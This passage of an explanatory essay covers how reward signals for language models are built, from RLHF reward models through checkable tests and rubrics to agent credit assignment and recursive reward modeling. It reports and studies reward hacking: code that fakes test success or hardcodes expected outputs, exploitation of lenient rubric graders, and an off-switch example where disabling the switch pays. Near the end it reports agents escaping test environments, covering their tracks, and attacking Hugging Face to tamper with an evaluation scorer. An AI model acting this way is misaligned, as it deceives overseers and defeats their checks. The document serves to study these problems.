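GRPO also limits how much an answer's probability can change in one update. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and ignores any gain from raising that ratio above 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the gain stops once a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which allows a factor of 11. A low limit stopped many tokens from contributing to learning, but a high one could make training unstable.

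DeepSeek kept a loose KL penalty. It gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move a long way over 10,400 steps. InstructGPT's penalty always measured drift from the same fine-tuned model.

GRPO also drops PPO's value model, which predicts how much reward to expect, and uses the group's average reward instead. A value model is usually about as big as the policy, and predicting the final result from a partial answer is hard.

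### Tülu 3: tests after comparisons

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained their model with DPO and then with PPO in a last stage they called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." This stage kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a test. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0, less the KL penalty.

The roughly 30,000 prompts were of two kinds. For maths problems, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. For instructions with precise constraints, the researchers wrote a checking function for each type of constraint. The table gives scores before and after this stage for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

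| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were small and mostly limited to the skills the tests measured. Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse elsewhere. The further a policy moved from its starting point, the lower its average score usually was. So even when a test is correct, a policy can over-optimize for it and lose abilities the test doesn't measure.

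Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the test results on GSM8K, but the test results alone worked better, and the combination made average scores noisier. They had trained that reward model on general preferences, so the experiment doesn't rule out that one specialised in maths would help. PPO's value model gave the best results when it started from a copy of a reward model, so the final runs still relied on learned preferences to estimate progress, even though a program decided the reward.

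### DeepSeek-R1: where the learned reward went

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning and no human comparisons. The model received one reward for correct answers to maths, coding and logic problems and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

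DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models in this stage because they were prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. As evidence of reward hacking, *DeepSeek-R1* includes a training run in which a helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell. The run shows that training for helpfulness can damage reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about reward models trained to judge code.

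R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged that. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages. The last two columns give scores on two tests of how well a model answers ordinary requests, with another model as the judge:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
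| R1 after imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on mixed rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

In the last stage, DeepSeek used tests for reasoning questions and learned reward models for general ones. One reward model scored helpfulness from the final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Another scored safety from both the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

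In this stage, R1 gained 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, while its maths scores barely changed. Part of the gain may reflect model judges' preferences, because the helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers in which DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, had chosen the better answer using the same prompt format as Arena-Hard. But R1 also did well with human judges, sharing first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

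DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers to avoid the length bias that had affected earlier reward models. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. R1's training therefore still used learned reward models, but much of the human judgement behind the helpfulness model came indirectly, through what V3 had learned from people.

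### Written principles and rubrics

Many tasks have no test but do have standards that people can write down. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early method for using such standards. People wrote a list of principles, and a model revised its own answers to follow them. A model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from those choices. The principles replaced human comparisons for harmlessness but not for helpfulness.

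OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A judge model that is given the rules scores the answers. People supply their judgement by writing the rules, and nobody has to write example answers.

A rubric is more specific, since it usually applies to a single prompt. It lists criteria with weights, and a model marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric is:

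- warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (weight 5);
- advises asking a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3);
- suggests an alternative painkiller (weight 2).

An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7/10, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a checkable reward is a rubric with one criterion, which a program marks by comparing the answer with the known correct answer.

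People can read a rubric and argue with it, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. But people don't always write the rubrics:

- In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model looked at seven answers to each question, ranked from best to worst, and wrote three to five criteria. These stayed fixed during training. The judgement enters through the ranking.
- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes models trained to write rubrics for research reports. As the title indicates, the rubrics are learned from human preferences, so comparisons still shape the reward at one remove.
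- QuRL, one of the methods that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys, extracts criteria for each question from web pages, and so relies on what people have already written there.
- In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model learned to write rubrics from 19,000 examples by a larger model. Three DeepSeek models revised their writing with its criteria. For one of them the result scored the same as with human-curated rubrics (0.803), and for the other two it scored slightly higher (0.846 against 0.824, and 0.864 against 0.838).

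The last result suggests that writing criteria for ordinary prompts takes little human labour. It is weaker evidence about specialised work, where a model may not know which criteria matter.

### Judges that reason before they score

A language model used as a judge can analyze an answer in writing before giving a verdict, which a conventional reward model doesn't do. While preparing R1's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek used such a judge for questions that its rules couldn't mark. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and had to explain its analysis before marking the model's answer correct or incorrect.

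A model that judges answers and explains its verdicts can recognize answers that are right but worded differently from the reference. Researchers can examine its explanations, although these may not match how it reached its verdicts. DeepSeek used such a judge to select training examples, which gives the trained model less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would.

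Human judgement enters each kind of reward at a different point:

| Reward | What gives the score | Where people's judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, as in InstructGPT | A network fitted to comparisons | Contractors rank answers |
| Matching answer | A program | People set the question and the right answer |
| Test cases | A program that runs the code | People set the problem and write solutions to check the tests against |
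| Judge with a reference answer | A model that explains, then marks | People supply the marking instructions and often the reference |
| Written principles | A model | People write the principles |
| Rubric | A model that marks each criterion | People write the criteria, or supply the judgements or texts that a model derives them from |

A model may even write some of the programming tests. For 7,655 contest problems whose official tests weren't public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. The researchers discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then kept those that caught incorrect submissions. The quality of the reward depended on these old submissions, which were mostly written by human competitors.

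### How policies game tests

A test can be wrong or incomplete, and a policy can learn to pass it without doing the task, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied what happens when a model learns to cheat. The researchers made the test cases for 103 coding problems incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. A program could still pass either by exiting with a success signal before any test ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these problems with GRPO, and a control on a version with the loopholes closed.

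Their concern was emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in a narrow setting spreads to unrelated ones. Before training, they fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. If the model treated cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat might not make it worse in other ways. The documents did not protect the model, as the paper's full title states.

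Cheating can also come from the example answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) separates the test result from the true mathematical correctness of an answer, so the researchers could measure exactly how often a model cheated. They fine-tuned open models on answers from another model. The models learned to cheat when only 1% of those answers contained cheating, a share that is easy to miss in a dataset of 800,000. The cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

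Developers of the most capable models have the same problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It said it had renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Anthropic gave no figures for how common such environments were, so outsiders can't tell how much of the misaligned behaviour came from faulty rewards.

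### How policies game rubrics

A rubric can fail because the model applying it makes mistakes or because its criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model marking its answers against rubrics. Three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only.

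At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy's answers had just begun to meet, according to the training grader. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected:

| Subject | Weak grader, early in training | Weak grader, at the end | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

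By the end of training in medicine, about two-thirds of the new credit the weak grader gave was undeserved. That grader had agreed with the reference judges on 82.9% of criteria when it marked the policy's answers before training, but training pushes the policy towards the criteria where the grader is too generous. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

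The reference judges also make mistakes, though they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the figures conservative.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one that gave one of two required warnings. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated. In 29.4%, it accepted something related but imprecise. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

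A better grader didn't fix faults in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the policy trained with the strong grader, but judges without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so an answer could gain by including more and lost nothing for a false statement. In the ibuprofen example, an answer that met all three criteria and also gave a dangerous dose would score 1.0.

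Rubrics can include penalties. If the example had a fourth criterion, "gives a dangerous dose", with weight −5, an answer would earn those 5 points by avoiding the mistake. The answer with the dangerous dose would then score 10/15, or 0.67. But someone has to foresee the mistake to write the criterion, and that difficulty led Christiano and colleagues to learn rewards.

Most of the proposed remedies address one of these two causes:

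- Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign that training should stop without consulting better judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap closes as the policy absorbs what the rubric asks for. It tracked the reference judges' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. The weak grader's own score kept rising almost to the end of training.
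- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimizing against the same rubric. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, since methods that act during training leave those faults in place.
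- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, so they could see when a policy started to exploit them. They also tested an agent that looks for that point in training logs. Planted biases may be easier to find than those that developers don't know about.

### Displaced, or confined to tasks without a test?

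Tülu 3 and R1 both use checkable rewards instead of learned ones for tasks with a reliable test. This is a limited setback for reward modeling, which Christiano and colleagues proposed for tasks with no score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that tests, in turn, are useful only where there is a known right answer.

The published methods suggest that learned reward models have a confined role in tasks without a test. DeepSeek trained R1 against reward models for general questions, but only for a few hundred steps. It concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. Rubrics are now an alternative to reward models on these tasks, but they also depend on a learned judge, which a policy can exploit in similar ways.

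Tests and rubrics can be combined, sometimes on the same task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that got better results by using tests for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone. Rubrics can also help where a test exists, by penalizing faulty steps in a solution that reaches the right answer.

Developers also still use comparisons to evaluate finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the quality of Chinese writing as wins, losses and ties against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 527 comparisons of written reports, only 15 were ties. These results show how developers measure writing when no test exists, but not which reward trained the model. R1's report is unusually informative about training, giving the size of the preference data, who labelled it and how many steps used it.

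Newer training methods have displaced people's own comparisons. In R1's training, a model made the helpfulness comparisons that contractors had made for InstructGPT, and with rubrics people may do no more than write the criteria or supply examples. Human judgement still matters, but it enters earlier and in smaller amounts, so a mistake in a rubric or a test can affect many answers before anyone sees them.

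The 2018 plan was meant to reach tasks that people can't judge without help, and for many of these a rubric doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who can't tell whether a long scientific argument is sound may still be able to list what a good one should contain. But a model grading against that list can give credit for every item without establishing that the argument is sound.

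## The agent framing: dropped for chatbots, needed again for tool-using models

Chatbot training usually scores one answer to one prompt, whether with a reward model, a test or a rubric. The 2018 plan was about an agent that acts, sees the result, and acts again. Developers could set most of that problem aside for chatbots, but it came back when they began training models to use tools.

### The agent alignment problem

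Leike and colleagues defined the agent alignment problem as a sequential decision problem, with the actions, observations and policy of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent's actions can change the state of the environment, which the agent may see only in part. A policy solves the problem if it behaves as the user intends. The solution therefore depends on the user as well as the environment, since two people may want different things from the same cleaning robot.

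This definition describes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) without a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Users could convey their intentions through demonstrations, scores or comparisons. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the user specifies a reward for every step.

The difficulty depends partly on what the agent can do. A robot arm can do less than an agent with a web browser, and choosing music offers fewer chances to cause damage than cleaning a room. Leike and colleagues thought that more capable agents might behave in more surprising ways but also be better at avoiding unsafe situations.

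### One prompt, one answer, one score

RLHF for chat reduces the sequence to a single step, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. In this setup, the agent sees a situation, picks one option, receives a reward, and then faces a new situation that its choice did not influence. In chat, the situation is the prompt and the option is a whole answer. Lambert and colleagues describe RLHF this way, treating the full text as one action and setting the discount factor γ to 1.

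*REBEL* (2024) justifies the bandit formulation on the grounds that choosing a token has a certain effect, which is to add that token to the text. One can also describe writing as a sequence in which each token is an action and the only reward comes at the end. If the discount factor γ is 1, the total reward is the answer's score, as in the bandit, so both descriptions have the same best policy. If γ were 0.99, a score of 1 would be worth 0.37 after 100 tokens and less than 0.01 after 500, so training would favour short answers.

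With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers. An untrained policy would have almost no chance of finding a good one, but a pretrained model already gives most of its probability to sensible text.

The bandit formulation is older than chatbots. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers who improved translation systems with user feedback had already treated a whole translated sentence as one action, and their algorithms differed little from RLHF. In this respect, RLHF for text resembles that work more than the robot experiments of 2017.

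### What the one-step view leaves out

When an agent loses a game of Go, training has to work out which of its many moves were responsible, and an early mistake changes every later position. In a chat answer, training still has to learn which words led to the score, but nothing outside the text responds between one word and the next. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that comparing clips can teach a reward model to give credit along the way, which a bandit with one reward per answer can't do directly.

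Exploration also matters less for chatbots. Two of the 2018 challenges were that agents may explore too little and that some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. A pretrained chatbot samples from answers it can already write, and a terrible answer in training does no damage.

The off-switch problem needs at least two steps, because an agent in a one-step problem (a bandit) has no later reward to protect. Suppose an agent can earn one point per step for ten steps, but someone will switch it off after the third. It will earn 3 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it spends the first step disabling it.

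The chatbot formulation leaves out side effects by assuming that an answer has no influence on the next prompt. But an answer that makes an angry user angrier may affect the rest of the conversation and what the user does afterwards. The answer's score reflects these effects only if the judge thinks of them.

The 2018 plan also had the reward model and the agent train at the same time. OpenAI gave this up for practical reasons after its 2019 experiments, though the one-step view didn't require it.

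### Simplification or postponement

Dropping the agent framing loses almost nothing when a model gives a single answer, and it may have made chatbots safer. *MONA* (2025) explains how myopic training, which rewards only the next action, can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for writing tests that its program later passes, so it can learn to write easy ones. Myopic training removes that incentive because the reward for the tests doesn't depend on what happens later.

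Chat RLHF is myopic because it has only one step, so in this respect it resembles one of the rivals to the 2018 plan. *MONA* proposes keeping the myopic objective for agents that take many steps and having an overseer approve each action according to its expected long-term value. The 2018 objection to myopic training, that the person has to foresee long-term effects, also applies here, and *MONA* acknowledges that very long or consequential single steps are hard to evaluate.

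Others think the simplification discarded something essential. In a 2025 essay, David Silver, who leads reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton called for AI that learns mainly by acting in the world (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). They wrote that RLHF had avoided the need for value functions, which estimate future reward, that human data had reduced the need to explore, and that the field had arguably "thrown out the baby with the bathwater".

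Their complaint is about capability. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the Alignment Forum post that quotes them, objects on safety grounds. Companies were building chatbots, so they had good reason to choose the simpler problem. But success with chatbots is weak evidence that reward modeling can handle off-switches, side effects or long plans, because training chatbots never required it to.

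### Robots and control after 2017

Research on robots and simulated control still treated tasks as sequences of steps. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey describes a deep-network version of TAMER that outperformed its human trainers at the task. This supports the 2018 claim that an agent can outperform the person who judges it. In another method from the survey, a supervisor blocked catastrophic actions during training, and a classifier could learn from those cases to block unsafe actions itself.

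The 2017 method had a weakness that took longer to measure. The reward model learned from comparisons of whole clips, but policy training used its rewards for single steps. Suppose one reward model gives each of a clip's five steps a value of 1, and another gives one step 5 and the rest 0. Both predict the same total, so comparing clips can't tell them apart, but they would train the policy very differently. Many varied comparisons can narrow the possibilities, though a few hundred may not be enough.

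*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this mismatch matters. The method learns from comparisons how much better each action is than the alternatives, called its advantage, but uses only the total for each clip. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded clips, giving every action in a clip the same weight, exp(A/λ), where A is the clip's total advantage and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1, a clip with a total of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a clip with a total of 0.

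The researchers compared this with a version that weights each action separately, using the same kind of advantage model. The table gives average success on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, for two network designs:

| Comparisons | Clip weights, simple network | Clip weights, transformer | Step weights, simple network | Step weights, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
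| 50 | 51% | 52% | 40% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 78% | 67% | 63% |

They also trained the advantage model once, on 64-step clips, and then shortened the clips for policy training. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. A mismatch in clip length between the two stages therefore lowers success even when the comparisons don't change.

The data favoured clip weights, however. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to occur in the same clips. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting single steps would suit clips that mix good and bad actions. Most of their labels came from a program, but ten people supplied 50 comparisons each for two of the tasks. With these human labels, the simple-network version of the method opened the door 86% of the time, against 77% for the best rival. On the button-pressing task,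 the difference was within the margin of error. All the tasks were simulated, as they had been in 2017.

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to ask about single steps from the start. Khorasani and colleagues describe feedback in which a person sees one situation and picks the better of two actions. This gives more precise information, but people may struggle to judge a single movement of a many-jointed robot. On six simulated control tasks, Khorasani and colleagues' algorithm matched or beat a standard one that learns from the true reward. Their algorithm generated the preferences from its own estimates of each action's value, so the result doesn't show that people could supply them.

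### Tool use brings the steps back

A language model that uses tools is close to the agent of 2018. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual form of such a task: the model receives a question, and at each turn it writes some reasoning, takes an action, such as calling a search tool, and receives an observation. Its final answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains that preference training is a degenerate case of this process, with only one step. A tool-using agent sees only part of its environment, its actions can change things outside the text, and the results are uncertain.

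Credit assignment becomes difficult again. Suppose a task takes 40 tool calls, each has a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds only 13% of the time. A failed run contains between two and three wrong calls on average, but training on the outcome alone discourages all 40. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that many well-known methods, including DeepSeek-R1's, focus on single answers and do not apply to long interactions. Training over many steps is often unstable and hard to scale.

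The reward can come from several places:

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the outcome | The environment or a program scores the finished task | One signal has to cover the whole run |
| Judge of each step | A strong language model grades the agent's actions as it works | It needs a reliable judge |
| Process reward model | A trained network scores each step | Its scores can drift away from whether the final answer is right |
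| Credit estimated from the outcome | An algorithm divides the final result among the steps | It inherits any fault in the final test |

Outcome tests are the simplest source of reward. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns a number between 0 and 1 after the last turn, based on how much of the task the agent completed. Passing a unit test along the way can earn the agent a smaller reward.

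Process reward models most closely resemble the 2017 method. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) reviews several, including AgentPRM, which scores an action by its promise and by the progress it makes towards the goal. Another method in the review learns step rewards from preferences between whole trajectories, applying the approach of Christiano and colleagues to language agents instead of robots. The mismatch that Taranovic and colleagues measured could affect this method too, although their evidence comes only from simulated control.

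Much recent work tries to avoid a learned reward and estimates credit from the final result instead:

- *TRACE* (2026) keeps the final test as its anchor and adds credit after each tool call. In its experiments, the agent started improving earlier than without this credit.
- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) revises the estimated value of each step after the run has finished, when the outcome is known.
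- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for each step. It sets the mixture by how unlikely the model's own response was at that step.
- *AttnSR* (2026) uses the network's attention, which indicates what earlier text it draws on, to estimate which steps mattered for the final response. If the result is better than a running average, those steps gain reward, and otherwise they lose it. On ScienceWorld, a test environment, this improved scores at every checkpoint with 29.9% fewer interactions.

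These results come from the developers' own tests on a few environments, so it is too early to say which approach will last. As in the 2018 plan, training handles credit assignment, but in these methods a program usually does the judging, and nobody has to compare two runs.

Exploration has also returned, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) studies it for tool use and coding. The safety problems that a one-step formulation leaves out have returned too. The 2018 list also included incentives to disable monitoring and get around containment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents escaped from test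 environments or tried to cover their tracks.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the inquiry he carried out with METR. Leike and colleagues had called the tampering examples of their day "somewhat contrived", but that description doesn't fit agents that use real tools to target a real scorer. The investigators inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, and the incident took place in an evaluation, so it is not direct evidence of tampering with a training reward. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such behaviour comes from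 particular reinforcement learning training.

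## Recursive reward modeling: models that help judge the next model

An agent that works for hours with real tools may produce something that nobody can judge unaided. Leike and colleagues noted that the work may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network. Its effects may also take a long time to appear, as they would if someone introduced a new gene into an ecosystem. They proposed recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people judge a more capable model.

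### The procedure, with a novel as the example

Call the agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The procedure goes as follows:

1. People train A₁ by ordinary reward modeling on tasks they can judge unaided.
2. A₂ attempts a harder task. A₁ helps people judge the attempts, and A₂'s reward model learns from their judgements.
3. A₂ helps people judge A₃, and the cycle continues.

In the 2018 example, A₂ writes fantasy novels. A₁ summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and each involves much less writing than a novel. The user reads A₁'s notes and decides how good the novel is.

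The user still makes every judgement, but A₁ does a growing share of the work behind those judgements. Leike and colleagues expected people's contribution to become more abstract at each level. They compared the arrangement to a company where managers evaluate only their direct reports, with help from other teams, and the chief executive takes instructions from the user.

Checking A₁'s summary of the novel's plot requires knowing the plot, so the people who train A₁ also need help, perhaps from a model that summarises one chapter at a time.

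The list of things to check can also be incomplete. If nobody checks whether a plot is original, A₂ may learn to borrow plots. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could look for omissions. They also thought it might be better to train all the agents together, so that the helpers would practise on the kind of work they would assess.

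### Amplification, debate and imitation

Recursive reward modeling closely resembled other ideas from the same period, and even its inventors had trouble saying how it related to them. In the comments on Vika's post announcing the plan, Wei Dai asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that the agenda would get more resources but disappointed that DeepMind had probably not found an independent approach.

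Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing recursive reward modeling, his group had taken Christiano's "amplification" to mean something quite different, which their paper called imitation of expert reasoning. He now thought the term covered that method, debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, and said it wasn't obvious to him what it left out.

Christiano then defined iterated amplification as a process with two steps. The amplification step makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and calling on the agent for each one. The distillation step trains a fast new agent, using the amplified one as its expert. The new agent then goes through amplification in turn. He hoped that both steps would preserve alignment, and expected one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

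Recursive reward modeling fits this definition. The person helped by A₁ is the amplified expert, and reward modeling is the distillation step that produces A₂. Christiano said debate did not fit at first sight, though he and Geoffrey Irving believed that debate and iterated amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

A reader of the thread asked how the method would handle a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, which an agent might split into 1 + 2, 3 + 4 and a final addition. Leike answered that splitting the task this way was imitation of expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, the agent can do the task in any way, and only the evaluation is split up.

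| Method | What the helper does | What the new model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert reasoning | Solves pieces of the task | The combined answer, which it copies |
| Debate | Argues against a copy of itself | The judge's verdict on who won |
| Recursive reward modeling | Helps a person evaluate the finished work | A reward model fitted to the person's judgements |
| Iterated amplification | Any of several kinds of help | Whatever the helped expert produces or approves |

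People can sometimes break down the evaluation of a task when they don't know how to break down the task itself. A person may not know how to split "write a good novel" into steps but still be able to list what to look for in a good novel.

### One agent proposes, another objects

Leike also explained how the scheme could extend what a person can judge. One agent proposes a plan, and another points out its greatest weakness. The person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis.

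Suppose the plan is to move a clinic's records to a new computer system over a weekend. The critic objects that if the transfer fails, the staff will have no records on Monday. The person judging the plan may not know enough to find this problem, but can recognise it once the critic points it out.

Let φ(x, y) mean that plan x passes despite objection y. The planner wins if the plan passes, and the critic wins if it fails. A good plan is one that passes whatever the critic says, and such a plan exists if

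∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

With a critic that raises objections, the formula is ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means "there is a plan x that passes for every objection y." Ordinary reward modeling corresponds to the simpler formula ∃x φ(x), in which the person checks the plan directly. If there are 200 possible objections, a person working alone has to consider all of them, while a person with a perfect critic has to consider only the worst. Each further level adds another alternation of quantifiers. For example, adding a third agent that answers objections gives ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z).

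In complexity theory, each additional alternation generally makes a harder class of problems solvable. Leike and colleagues pointed out that almost every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternations, and took this as a sign that the method could apply to a very general range of tasks. Christiano called the analogy loose, because training doesn't find the best action at each step.

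The most serious part of this looseness is that the words "for every objection" hold only if the critic finds the worst one. If the critic misses it, the person approves a bad plan with more confidence than before. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes made the same point about debate, saying that a debater's victory is evidence for an answer only if the opponent has raised all the relevant criticisms. She wouldn't trust the result of a single debate between untrained models. The hope was that long training to win debates would produce a model that gives correct answers.

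### The induction argument

In mathematics, a proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the first case, and that whenever it is true of one case it is true of the next. Leike and colleagues thought that someone could argue for the alignment of the whole chain in the same way:

- **Start:** A₁ is aligned, because people can judge its tasks directly.
- **Step:** If one agent is aligned, a person with its help can judge the next agent correctly, and reward modeling then aligns that agent too.
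- **Conclusion:** Every agent in the chain is aligned.

The argument in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" depends on reward modeling working at each level and on errors not accumulating without limit, and the paper calls error accumulation an important open question. A proof by induction about numbers avoids this problem because each statement is either true or false. Alignment comes in degrees, so if every agent is slightly worse aligned than the one before, each step can look sound while later agents end up much less aligned than the first.

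Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the open question. Suppose each level preserves a correct judgement 95% of the time. After five levels, 0.95⁵ = 77% of judgements are still correct. If a check catches half of each level's errors, 0.975⁵ = 88% survive. A different kind of check would let each level repair half of the wrong judgements it inherits:

| | After 1 level | After 5 levels | After 20 levels |
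|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| Half of each level's new errors caught | 97.5% | 88% | 60% |
| Half of inherited errors repaired | 95% | 91% | 91% |

Repairing old errors stops the decline, rather than only slowing it as catching new ones does. Leike and colleagues hoped the process could correct itself this way, perhaps by using several agents or training some to look for mistakes.

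The calculation assumes that errors are random, but training makes them less random. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the policy moved towards the weak grader's mistakes. A helper that is right 95% of the time on ordinary work may be right much less often on the work of an agent trained against its judgement.

### Summaries of whole books, 2021

OpenAI ran the fullest test of the idea, on a team managed by Leike and Christiano. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time.

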